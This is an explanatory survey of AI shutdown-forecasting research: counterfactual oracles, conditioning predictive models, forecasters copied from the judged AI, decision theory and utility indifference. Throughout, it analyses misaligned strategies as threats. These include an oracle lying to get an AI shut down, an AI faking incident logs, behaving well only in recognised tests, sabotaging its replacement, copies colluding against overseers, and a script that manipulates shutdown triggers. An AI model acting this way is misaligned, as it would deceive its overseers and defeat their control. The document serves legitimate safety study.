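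The random draw that decides whether a forecast is erased must not depend on the forecast, but a well-meant safety exception could make it do so. Suppose the operators decide never to erase a forecast above 50%, so that they can't miss a serious warning. Under the penalty, any forecast above 50% then guarantees a reward of zero, which is the best the oracle can get, so all its forecasts would be above 50%. Under the positive score, it would never go above 50%, even for an AI that is 90% likely to cause an incident.

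The oracle also must not be able to predict the draw. If it could, it would know when people were going to read its answer. Its reward in those cases is zero whatever it writes, so it would have no reason to be accurate in the cases that matter to the operators.

Even if the draw is perfectly random, the oracle could still tamper with the automated scorer. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) first claimed that an oracle could not cheat if a secure system only measured the distance between its answer and the truth. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical system in the same world as the oracle. He compared "Just make it hard to hack" to the hope of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, because people would still be running something that looks for ways around them. Dai replied that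 a simple scorer should at least reduce the risk, but later withdrew the claim that cheating was impossible.

The exchange raised the harder problem that training might produce either a model that tries to make its answer match the truth or one that tries to make the scorer record a match. The two behave identically until the second gets a chance to tamper with the scorer. If the first found a way out of its confinement, it too might try to change the truth to fit its answer. Dai concluded that the model would have to minimise its error while ignoring any influence it has on the outcome, and called this a rather unnatural kind of agent to train.

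Rubi and Johannes make a related distinction in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Someone who answers whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight is talking about a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress friends in the real one. Likewise, an oracle can answer about the case where nobody reads its answer, but choose that answer for its effects when people do read it. Erasure removes the incentive to do this for a better score, but not the incentive from any other goal the oracle may have learned in training.

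### A random choice of training episodes

Dai's main point was that the design looks much more ordinary in machine-learning terms. In *supervised learning*, a model makes a prediction, receives the correct answer, and adjusts to reduce its error. Erasure means that the current episode is used for training, so developers hide the prediction until the correct answer is in and then update the model. In all other episodes, people read the prediction and the model doesn't learn from the result.

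This makes the terms "reward" and "shutdown" partly unnecessary, since skipping an update has the intended effect of a zero reward without training the model on uninformative zeros. It also explains why the episodes should be chosen at random, after the prediction is made. Dai quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed much the same scheme under another name, on this point. If a learner can't tell which cases will become training data, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases in which people use it. A model trained only on old records lacks this guarantee, because the world may have changed since, or people may now be asking about situations that its own answers created.

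Dai nevertheless thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were misleading to call their designs "both safe and useful". The model may perform badly while it adjusts to a change in the world. A hostile party might gain control of the records used to score it, and a model that foresaw this would match its answers to that party's records. Training may also produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy in the current episode.

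### Rewards that carry over

Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle to care only about the reward from the current episode. This is essential because an oracle that also cares about later episodes can use an answer that people read today to make tomorrow's question easier.

Consider an oracle that forecasts each week whether an AI will have an incident, when the true risk is 10% a week. The operators switch the AI off permanently if the forecast reaches 20%. If this week's forecast is erased before anyone reads it, the oracle's expected penalty is 0.09 for an honest forecast and 0.10 for a forecast of 20%. But if people read the false forecast, they switch the AI off, and the expected penalty for an erased forecast next week falls from 0.09 to zero. Lying therefore reduces the oracle's total expected penalty if it cares about next week more than about a ninth as much as this week. Making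 erasure rarer barely changes this threshold, because it reduces the added penalty this week and the avoided penalty next week by about the same proportion.

Whether training would produce an oracle that looks ahead like this depends partly on the training method. One commenter on Dai's post described an algorithm that would produce one. It leaves a model alone after each success and scrambles it after each failure, so any model that survives for a long time must be good at succeeding in future episodes, and one way to succeed is to arrange for easy ones. Dai argued that ordinary *gradient descent*, which nudges a model towards a lower error on the current example, discourages this kind of planning, and the commenter agreed. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was less reassured, because methods that select among populations of models can reward success across episodes directly,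 and even ordinary training might produce a far-sighted model if such models are simpler or easier to find.

### More than one oracle

The design also fails if people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. In the company example, if a second oracle correctly forecasts 6, the profit would rise to 7.8 whenever people read that forecast, so the first oracle would learn to forecast nearly 7.8.

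The rule is hard to keep when the second oracle belongs to someone else. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's, and they can settle only on fixed points. If two such oracles forecast the profit of the company above, and the public always reads one when the other is erased, their forecasts climb from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid.

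When forecasts can trigger a shutdown, a second oracle can make the first one's forecasts falsely reassuring. Suppose a regulator's oracle correctly warns that an AI has a 30% risk of causing harm if it runs. When the developer's forecast is erased, this warning gets the AI switched off unless the warning is erased too. If each oracle has an independent 1% chance of erasure, the AI runs in only 1% of the cases that train the developer's oracle. That oracle will learn to forecast a 0.3% risk, and people who read only its forecast will think the AI is almost harmless.

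A shared random draw would fix both examples, because all the forecasts about a question would then disappear together. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same idea to one oracle that answers several questions, scoring all its answers within a single erasure event. But competing companies and regulators would have to agree on the draw, and human analysts who publish their own forecasts would have to take part. Rubi and Johannes add that a single operator may undo an erasure by accident. People who want an answer will tend to ask again in slightly different words, and the answers to related questions can reveal the hidden one.

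### Limiting the answer instead

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but allows only answers from a short list that they consider safe. An oracle that can reply only "yes" or "no" is unlikely to talk anyone into releasing it. Several such oracles can still be dangerous together. If five-bit answers are safe but ten-bit answers are not, two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer could deliver a harmful message, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

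Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers is a poor fit for shutdown decisions. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions are those where giving an answer can make it come true. Suppose an oracle may answer only "incident" or "no incident", gets a point for being right, and can predict that "incident" will cause a shutdown. "Incident" is then never right, because the shutdown prevents the incident. Even for an AI with a 90% risk, "no incident" is right 10% of the time, so the oracle always gives that answer. A short list does help when combined with erasure, since a counterfactual oracle that can report only a percentage has little room for a persuasive message.

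### An answer about another world

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question assumes nobody will read the answer, even though the people asking know this is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". In Heitzig's startup example, the founder has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle stays silent. A counterfactual oracle would report 0.4, and reading that number would lower her chance to about 0.31.

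Armstrong had already conceded much of this in *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles. Armstrong writes there that an answer may mean nothing real to its readers because it concerns a world they don't live in, and suggests making that world informative by committing in advance to what will happen in it. For example, a funder choosing among a million research projects could promise to fund two random teams for a year if the answer is erased, and to compare them at the end. The oracle then forecasts which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival, and the funder can act on the forecast if it isn't erased.

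For shutdowns, this reply is fairly strong. The operators want to know what would happen if the AI kept running, and if they commit to running it after an erasure, the oracle's answer describes that case. The objection still applies when reading the forecast changes something besides the decision. For example, if operators read a forecast of 5% risk and stop reviewing the AI's work, the real risk may rise to 12%, because the forecast assumed the reviews would continue.

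*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) offers a second defence that needs no reward. A *sequence predictor* receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. On some occasions a special erasure signal appears in the series and nobody sees the prediction. The predictor always gives its best prediction on the assumption that this signal has appeared, whether or not it has. Armstrong argues that such an answer is easier to interpret than a self-confirming one because it is defined without a loop, as what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction. People can also compare it with the prediction made without that assumption. For the company above, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap would show how much the forecast itself could move the result.

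Another approach is to keep the question about the real world but change how the oracle answers it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues build on Armstrong and O'Rourke's work but ask how likely an event would be if the oracle output q, for several values of q. In the earlier shutdown lottery, where operators switch an AI off with a probability equal to the forecast, the answer would be 27% if the oracle announced 10% and 21% if it announced 30%. Bengio and colleagues similarly treat a published prediction as an outside intervention, so that the predictor can model the prediction's effects without being trained on them. Each question then has a single answer. If several forecasts would be accurate once announced, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can audit, and if none would, it picks one that comes close.

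This meets Heitzig's objection, since the answers describe worlds in which people have read the forecast. But it gives up erasure's main practical advantage, a steady supply of real outcomes from the situation the oracle has to describe. Only one value of q is ever announced, so the answers for the other values have to come from the model's understanding of people. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

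### The judged system still has a stake

All these designs address the forecaster's incentives. A separate AI whose survival depends on the forecast still gains almost as much as before by manipulating the evidence. In the earlier example, manipulation raised a judged system's expected utility from 4 to 8.1. If a counterfactual oracle makes the forecast and the AI runs unconditionally in the 1% of cases with erasure, its expected utility is 4.06 without manipulation and 8.11 with it. Erasure therefore reduces the gain from manipulation by about 1%.

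The erased cases do help the oracle resist manipulation, because it can learn from them how AIs with clean logs later behave and how far to trust those logs. But if an AI hides its incidents during erased runs, the oracle learns that AIs with clean logs are safe.

The danger grows if the oracle answers in free text. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed asking the oracle to predict the most useful message its operators would write to their past selves a week after an erasure. The entrant then realized that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message, and the oracle would deliver it to people in the world where no erasure had occurred. A shutdown forecast is prone to this problem because the operators leave a suspect AI running in the cases that determine the answer.

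An AI being judged may also be able to work out when it is in an erased case. If it expects a forecast of 30%, knows that its operators stop any AI with a forecast above 20%, and is still running, it can infer that nobody has read the forecast. It then knows that its conduct will train the oracle, and it can behave well until the forecasts about it improve.

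## Asking a predictive model about a world without its own influence

A counterfactual oracle learns to leave out its own influence because people actually erase some of its answers. It may take less work to start with a model that has already learned to predict text, images or logs, describe to it a world in which nobody acts on its forecast, and ask what happens there. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an early post on this strategy, credits it to Janus, a pseudonymous researcher. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a detailed plan and examined how it could go wrong.

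### From an observation to a prediction

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Hubinger and colleagues argue that doing this well requires learning something about the world that produced the text. *Conditioning* means giving such a model an observation and asking what would accompany or follow it. The model infers which state of the world most likely produced the observation, then predicts from that state. For example, if the observation is a news story from tomorrow about buried treasure found in Toronto, the model should predict that the treasure is probably there today.

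Operators who are considering a shutdown could show the model a log entry recording that they threw away its forecast unread and left the AI running, then ask it to predict the AI's incident log a month later. But the model predicts only observations, which can be faked. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts the camera's pictures gives the same answer whether the diamond will stay in the vault or a thief will take it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. Similarly, if the AI would falsify its incident log, the correct prediction would be a clean log.

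### What an unlikely condition suggests

The model's predictions depend on the most likely explanation of its input, which may not be the one the operators intended. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model asked for something people rarely produce will treat a hostile AI as the likely author and predict what that AI would write. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't very capable, just as it would be unsafe to take advice from a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

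Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance that a hostile AI already controls the records and would fake any condition the operators ask about. If the condition would otherwise have a 1% chance of occurring, the hostile AI accounts for about 9% of the cases in which the condition appears in the records. If the condition would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance, that share rises to about 91%.

The operators can add conditions that make hostile AIs less likely, such as a collapse in AI investment or a solar flare that wrecks the electronics industry. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Such events lower the chance that anyone builds a hostile AI later, but not the chance that one already exists and is faking evidence of the event. The operators therefore can't safely choose a condition that is too unlikely compared with the chance of such a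 deception.

An unlikely condition can also lead the model to predict as if its data came from a simulation. Its predictions may then depend on its forecast of what the simulation's owners will do. Choosing better conditions doesn't help much, because anything the operators describe could also happen in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model with a fixed representation of the physical process that collects its data, but they think confirming that a model has one would require tools for looking inside it.

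### Why old records leave the question open

A model trained only on past data has never seen its own forecasts change anything. Hubinger and colleagues point out that its training therefore favors neither accounting for its influence nor ignoring it. The company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, for example, makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a profit forecast and 10.5 if people read a forecast of 10.5. Of two models that had predicted every past record perfectly, one might answer 6 and the other 10.5.

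Rubi and Johannes call this problem underspecification and describe other differences between models that cannot be detected from old records. When there are several fixed points, a model that maximises its expected score picks the one with the least uncertain outcome, whereas a model that just reports its estimate does not favour any of them. They see some reason to expect the second model, since it needs fewer calculations and does equally well in training.

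Models can also differ in whether their objectives cover later questions. A model that minimises its total error over all the questions it receives has an incentive to receive fewer, while one that maximises its total accuracy has an incentive to receive a rapid stream of easy ones. A model could also have the objective of making its forecasts look right in hindsight, in which case it would make them come true if it got the chance.

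One author thought a model trained on separate predictions would more likely than not optimize only for the current one, but added that nobody could guarantee or test this.

### A world in which people ignore the answer

Operators who want a forecast free of its own influence can ask about a world in which nobody pays attention to the forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictive model, so the answer may describe a world in which something strange has happened, such as a hostile AI taking over. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the condition more ordinary by having people commit in advance to erasing forecasts at random, then ask about a case in which the erasure occurs. But the model still receives only a report of the random draw, and its forecast may reflect the possibility that someone tampered with it.

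Other predictors create a more serious problem. Suppose nobody in the imagined world reads the forecast from a developer's model, but a regulator has its own model. The regulator's model predicts that the developer's model would have forecast a 30% risk, so the regulator switches the AI off. The developer's forecast has then changed the outcome even though nobody read it, and the developer's model must again search for a fixed point, a forecast that stays accurate given its own effect on the outcome.

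Rubi and Johannes consider asking about a world in which the oracle doesn't exist. People there would still want an answer, so they would probably build another oracle, and the first would have to predict the second one's answer. A commenter proposed instead imagining a law of nature that stops anyone from reading an oracle's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world should probably contain no powerful AI.

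Asking the model to imagine a world without powerful AIs may work when the question is what human scientists would discover, which is the main intended use. It cannot work for a shutdown forecast about a powerful AI, because the condition would remove the system the operators are asking about. The operators would have to keep that system in the imagined world and remove all the others, but it might itself be able to work out what the forecaster would have said.

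Rubi and Johannes also suggest replacing the forecast instead of removing it, so that people in the imagined world read fixed probabilities from a much simpler program. Suppose operators switch an AI off if the forecast risk is 20% or higher, and the actual risk is 30% if the AI runs. If the simple program always reports 10%, the AI runs, and the model correctly answers 30%. There is no loop, since the 10% doesn't depend on the model's answer. But if the program always reported 25%, the AI would be off and the correct answer would be zero. The operators therefore have to choose the replacement carefully and keep the choice away from the model.

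### Asking only about the past

Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a predictive model only about times before it existed, because its forecasts cannot affect the past. The operators could ask about the period between the model's latest training data and its construction, but that period is short. They could also ask how an earlier period would have gone if something had been different, but the model may know that the described events never happened, and may treat the description as fiction or as evidence of tampering.

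The model may also treat its own creation as certain. It may then steer every history it considers towards that event, and could even place the event too early and end up predicting its own influence. Another problem arises if the model takes into account that similar models will give similar answers, because it may then choose an answer that would be self-fulfilling if they all gave it.

Questions about the past often cover the wrong period for a shutdown decision. The operators could ask what an AI would have done in March with access to the company's servers, and the answer would be informative if neither the AI nor its surroundings had changed much since. A forecast for next month also depends on anything new, including how people react to the forecast.

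### A forecaster blind to consequences

The most direct remedy would be what Rubi and Johannes call a *consequence-blind* forecaster, one that never accounts for how its forecast affects the outcome. It could have a detailed model of the world, including the computer it runs on, but it would select its answer as if the rest of the world were fixed. A counterfactual oracle may lack this property, as their Harry Potter comparison illustrates.

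A consequence-blind model has to ignore its forecast's influence on the people who read it, on other AIs that anticipate it, and on the questions people ask next. A model that optimizes only its current answer has no incentive to influence later questions, unless it also reasons about similar models. In that case, it might give a slightly worse answer today because doing so is evidence that other copies are also giving answers that help one another, and each copy could then gain more than it loses.

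Even a consequence-blind model can run into loops if it predicts the real world. It may find a system just like itself there, predict that system's forecast, find another copy inside that prediction, and so on. Rubi and Johannes think the result may be safer than a forecast chosen for its effects, but they can't say which fixed point the process would reach. They wrote that full consequence-blindness would be ideal but was unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knew how to train for it. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that developers could control how a predictive model reasons about its influence.

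### The dispute over whether to pursue it

About a year after the paper appeared, one of its co-authors defended the research in *the case for predictive models*, but conceded that it had attracted little follow-up and that most of the authors had moved on. The co-author argues that accurate prediction is an unusually simple goal to train into a model, and that developers can train each prediction separately, which gives the model less incentive to behave well now for a later gain. The co-author also acknowledges that a little extra software is enough to turn a predictive model into an agent that pursues goals.

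A critic in the comments objected that conditioning gets less out of a model than ordinary training does, so developers who relied on it would have to wait for a larger, more dangerous model to do the same work. The co-author replied that larger models were coming anyway, and that their predictions would raise these problems whatever people used them for. The co-author had also turned to forecasts that are conditional on people's responses, which don't require imagining a world where nobody reads them. This approach seems better for shutdown decisions, because operators choose among a few responses that they can describe in advance.

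### When the forecast and the act share a source

The forecaster may be the judged system or a copy of it. Hubinger and colleagues note that if a model recognises that it is predicting its own next words, any words it writes are a correct prediction. Similarly, an AI that forecasts its own conduct can predict either good or bad conduct and make the prediction correct by acting accordingly.

Researchers already forecast models' behaviour by running the models or by building forecasters out of them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares asking a language model what it would do with having it act out scenarios written by another model. A grader checks whether it takes the predicted action in those scenarios. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to read a model's reasoning once and predict how often it would repeat its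 answer and how the answer would change if part of the question were missing. The forecasters started as copies of the models they were to predict, and others that started from randomised weights did worse. The copies were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same reasoning, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation.

When a copy of the AI makes the forecast, the forecast and the AI's conduct can match even though neither causes the other. Suppose a forecaster is right about an AI 90% of the time, and operators run the AI only if the forecaster predicts good behaviour. Running is worth 10 to the AI, misbehaving while running adds 2, and staying off is worth 0.

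- An AI with a policy of behaving runs 90% of the time, so its policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- An AI with a policy of misbehaving runs only when the forecaster is wrong, so its policy is worth 0.1 × 12 = 1.2.

But an AI that is already running gets 12 if it misbehaves and 10 if it behaves. The forecast has already been made, so misbehaving now cannot change it.

### Three ways for the AI to decide

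Philosophers know this conflict from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one holding $1,000. In a variant called Transparent Newcomb, you can see whether the million is there before you choose. An AI that finds itself running is in much the same position, since it can see that the forecast was favourable.

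MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) compare the main answers in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. The AI's act has no effect on the forecast, so a plan to misbehave adds 2q whenever the AI's chance q of running is above zero. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news. If the AI has to choose its plan before it learns the forecast, it would behave well, because good behaviour is evidence of a favourable forecast. Once it is running, it already knows the forecast was favourable, so it misbehaves.

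A *policy-level* theory recommends the rule that is best when judged before the AI learns anything about the forecast. The best-known version, functional decision theory, recommends the rule you would want every instance of your decision procedure to follow. An AI that reasons this way compares 9 with 1.2 and behaves even after it has started running.

| Way of deciding | Before it learns the forecast | Once it is running | What links the AI to the forecast |
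|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Only effects of its act |
| Evidential | Behaves | Misbehaves | Any evidence its act provides |
| Policy-level | Behaves | Behaves | Its decision rule |

The forecaster only has to be right more than about 54.5% of the time for a policy of behaving to be worth more than a policy of misbehaving. At 90% accuracy, misbehaving would have to add more than 80 before a policy-level AI preferred it.

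This good behaviour depends on the forecaster predicting what the AI does in real use. If the forecaster can only predict how the AI behaves in tests it recognises, a policy of behaving well in tests and misbehaving afterwards is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. A policy-level AI would then choose that policy, because it is worth more than either of the others.

A causal AI has a different incentive before the prediction is made. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it would then accept a binding commitment if it could. In the example, committing to behave would raise its expected utility from 1.2 to 9. That would be legitimate influence, but making the forecaster believe in a commitment that doesn't exist would raise the AI's expected utility to 10.8.

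MacDermott and colleagues also explain how to keep such problems consistent. If an AI always does the opposite of whatever forecast it reads, no forecast of its conduct can be right, but a forecaster could still correctly predict how it would respond to each possible forecast. The forecaster should therefore predict the AI's decision rule, including what the AI would do if it found itself running.

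### What this does to the graphical test

Under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, which *MONA* (2025) applies to agents that learn one step at a time, an AI has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. The forecast in this example comes before the act, so no such path runs through it and, by this criterion, the AI has no instrumental control incentive on it. That is correct for a causal AI, but it doesn't explain why a policy-level AI behaves well.

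The gap arises because the framework that Ward and colleagues use assumes that an outcome with no path from the agent's decision does not depend on the agent's policy either. A copy breaks that assumption, because the AI's policy also shapes the forecast. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes *mechanised graphs*, which add a node for the decision rule above each decision. In such a graph, one path runs from the rule to the decision and another from the rule through the forecast to utility. Searching for paths from the rule instead of the decision reveals the policy-level AI's incentive.

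An AI that uses evidential decision theory needs a different test, because its act and the forecast are connected only through a common source. This connection matters to the AI only until it learns the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier work on incentives assumed causal decision theory, and they propose using mechanised graphs to extend that work to other decision theories.

Another difficulty arises if the forecaster runs a separate copy of the AI. Even if both copies start from the same stored weights, physically changing one does not change the other. An AI that reasons at the level of policies would therefore still see no way for its own policy to affect the copy's behavior, unless it treated both as results of the same computation. Functional decision theory does treat them this way, but MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would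 learn the effects of changing a computation everywhere at once.

Cutting the causal links from the AI to the forecast may not be enough to remove its incentive to influence that forecast. A forecaster that reads only sealed records from an earlier copy gives a causal AI nothing to manipulate, but a policy-level AI may still choose its rule partly for how that rule made the earlier copy look. Whether that helps the operators depends on what the records measure. Operators also cannot easily choose how the AI makes decisions, and Hubinger and colleagues question whether decision theory is the right way to describe a trained predictor.

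### Running a copy to find out

Uncertainty can make even a causal AI behave well, because its present act might be the one that determines the forecast. Suppose the forecaster runs one perfect copy of the AI, and the AI cannot tell whether it is the copy or the original. If it is the copy, misbehaving prevents the original from running, which loses 10 if the original would have behaved. If it is the original, misbehaving gains 2. The AI therefore does better to behave if it thinks the chance that it is the copy is more than 1 in 6.

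This argument fails if the copy doesn't care what happens to the original, or if it can tell which one it is. Kovařík and colleagues, in their work on AI testing, show that an AI can infer whether it is being tested even from a situation that seems uninformative. If tests usually contain some sign that they are tests, its absence suggests real use, and a misaligned AI may then do best by misbehaving whenever it sees nothing unusual.

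Operators also have to decide whether a simulation is worth its cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. An honest AI would earn $50,000 for Alice and Bobble to share, while a dishonest one would steal the whole $150,000. If Alice has no way to check, she almost certainly declines. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI's code and learn what it will do, a better equilibrium becomes possible. Bobble tells its AI to steal 7% of the time, and Alice runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

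The AI steals less often when simulation is cheaper. Theft would cost Alice $100,000, so if the AI steals 7% of the time, a simulation saves her $7,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs. If the price fell to $1,000, the AI would steal 1% of the time, and Alice would still simulate five times out of six. But the equilibrium in which Alice refuses to deal with Bobble would also remain possible.

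The ability to simulate doesn't always help the player who has it, either. In another of their games, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when simulation is impossible. When simulation is free, the other player can commit to a different action, knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. An AI might similarly gain from a policy of sabotaging any attempt to replace it. A forecaster that correctly predicted the sabotage would forecast harm from a shutdown, and the operators might leave the AI running.

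Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation is perfectly reliable and that only one side can do it. They warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who together watch a simulation of their own interaction, in which the simulated players may do the same. It proves that this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, so any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can be stable.

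Such outcomes can include collusion as well as honest cooperation. MacDermott and colleagues worry that some decision theories could let AIs meant to keep one another in check collude against their overseers. A forecaster built from a copy of the system it judges might therefore report that the system is safe, expecting the same favour when their roles are reversed.

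## Compensating an AI for being shut down

A better forecaster does little to change what the AI gains by manipulating the forecast, because the AI still prefers one outcome to the other. *Utility indifference* removes that preference without changing the forecast. Developers adjust the AI's utility so that it always values shutdown and continuation equally.

A fixed value for shutdown can't keep an AI indifferent to shutdown for long, because the value of continuing changes as the AI works. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI that starts out indifferent gains a reason to avoid shutdown if it wins a lottery, and a reason to seek shutdown if it suffers a loss.

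### How the correction works

Soares and colleagues adapt a technique of Armstrong's that recalculates the value of shutdown from what the AI has done. Let U_N be the utility of the AI's ordinary goal, U_S a utility that rewards shutting down properly, and a the AI's first action. The AI's overall utility is:

- U_N, if nobody presses the shutdown button
- U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

The correction is f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

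The first term is a bonus equal to what the AI could expect to achieve in the cases where nobody presses the button. This removes the AI's reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts what the AI expects from the shutdown itself. Without this subtraction, an AI that valued continuing at 10 and a tidy shutdown at 3 would get 13 if shut down and only 10 if not, so it would try to cause a press.

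In the earlier example, where continuing was worth 10, compensation makes honest conduct worth 10 whatever the chance of shutdown. Manipulating the evidence lowers the value of continuing to 9, and so lowers the compensation to 9. Manipulation therefore reduces the AI's expected utility from 10 to 9, whereas without compensation it raised it from 4 to 8.1. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't sacrifice any of its ordinary goal just to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. The agent also still obeys the button, because the compensation adds the same amount to the value of every action it could take after the press. But if manipulation doesn't reduce the value of continuing, the AI has no reason either to manipulate or to avoid doing so.

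The compensation is an expectation about a world in which the AI continues, and the AI gains when that expectation rises. The AI can raise it by working better, which is harmless, but also by changing which cases end in continuation or by tampering with the program that estimates the compensation. The operators cannot check the estimate against what actually happens, because they have shut the AI down.

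### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the AI and tails 0. The AI can watch the coin, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the AI watches, the coin lands heads in half of the cases without a press, so watching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the AI builds the arm, which presses the button when the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and the AI receives the same amount as compensation when the arm presses the button. Building the arm therefore has an expected utility of 10, so the AI would give up almost 5 units of utility to have it.

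The arm does not affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. Soares and colleagues call this behavior *managing the news*, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory. The AI acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so it treats an arm that always presses the button after tails as a guarantee of heads. For the same reason, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads.

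The effect grows when good outcomes are rare. A gamble with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 is normally worth 10. If the AI can arrange its own shutdown after every loss, the gamble is worth 1,000 to it, so it would choose the gamble over a guaranteed 900.

When a forecast triggers the shutdown, the AI gains by making bad outcomes coincide with alarming forecasts. Suppose an AI running a port values a good month at 10 and a bad month at 0, the two are equally likely, and the forecaster gets it shut down half the time in either case, so its expected utility is 5. Now suppose it sets up a script in advance that adds suspicious entries to its logs after a bad month and removes them after a good one, which raises the chance of shutdown to 90% after bad months and lowers it to 10% after good ones. Of the months after which it continues, 90% are good, and its expected utility rises to 9. The overall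 rate of shutdown is still 50%, so operators who watched only that rate would not notice that the forecast now depended on whether the month went well instead of on how dangerous the AI was.

An AI might do worse than tamper with logs. Soares and colleagues warn that it might commit itself in advance to destructive acts after every disappointment. If people tended to shut the AI down after what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

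### The causal repair

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. This would replace "the expected utility in cases where nobody presses the button" with "the expected utility if something blocked the button and left everything else unchanged". Blocking the button doesn't affect the coin, so heads has a 50% chance with or without the arm. Both options are therefore worth 5, before subtracting the cost of the arm from the option that uses it. In the port example, the value of the script falls from 9 to 5.

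Designers can build this in by giving the shutdown button a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at random and having the AI plan as if the button will fail. Since the failure is unrelated to anything the AI does, the AI cannot make it coincide with good news.

In a 2025 online discussion, a participant argued that this kind of repair fully solves the narrow problem of switching an AI between two goals without giving it a reason to control the switch. In their example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. The payment is based on Bob's position and the traffic at the moment she presses the button, so he can't gain by having it pressed after bad luck, as he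 could if the payment assumed average luck.

That version works only if the calculation includes everything that influences whether the button is pressed. Suppose an AI builds a helper and goes dormant, and the helper then receives a whole number of units of material from 1 to 10, with each amount equally likely. The average is 5.5. If the helper presses the button whenever it receives 5 or fewer, the average without a press is 8, and a calculation based only on what the dormant AI knew would set the compensation at 8. Planning for a random failure of the button gives 5.5 whether or not the helper follows this rule.

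The participant's claim therefore seems right for the causal version, provided the AI understands what its actions cause. But forecasts usually do more than trigger shutdowns. Suppose operators who read an alarming forecast also cut off the AI's internet access. Blocking only the shutdown in the calculation leaves that restriction in place, so the AI still does better with a reassuring forecast. The compensation would have to cover everything the forecast changes.

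*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a related 2020 proposal by Holtman, which adds a term that cancels the expected effect of changing the agent's goal. The paper's own method applies to any goal and works even if the agent knows about it, so developers could use it with agents that learn without an explicit model of the world.

### Successors that ignore the button

Bob is so well insured that he won't spend even one minute on a route that passes near both landmarks, and an AI compensated just as fully for being shut down likewise won't put any effort into making its shutdown go well.

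Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose designing the machinery to halt on command gives the AI a utility of 10. A design that does not halt on command gives it 10.01, but makes a shutdown disastrous, with a utility of −1,000. If the AI is shut down after choosing the second design, it receives −1,000 plus a correction of 10.01 + 1,000, for a total of 10.01. This is more than the 10 it gets from the first design, so it chooses the machinery that nobody can stop. Such an AI might not interfere with its forecaster, but shutting it down would achieve little if its helper programs kept running.

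The causal repair doesn't change this, because the AI still plans only for the case in which it continues. Soares and colleagues thought this problem would be harder to fix than the problem of managing the news. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids it, but makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

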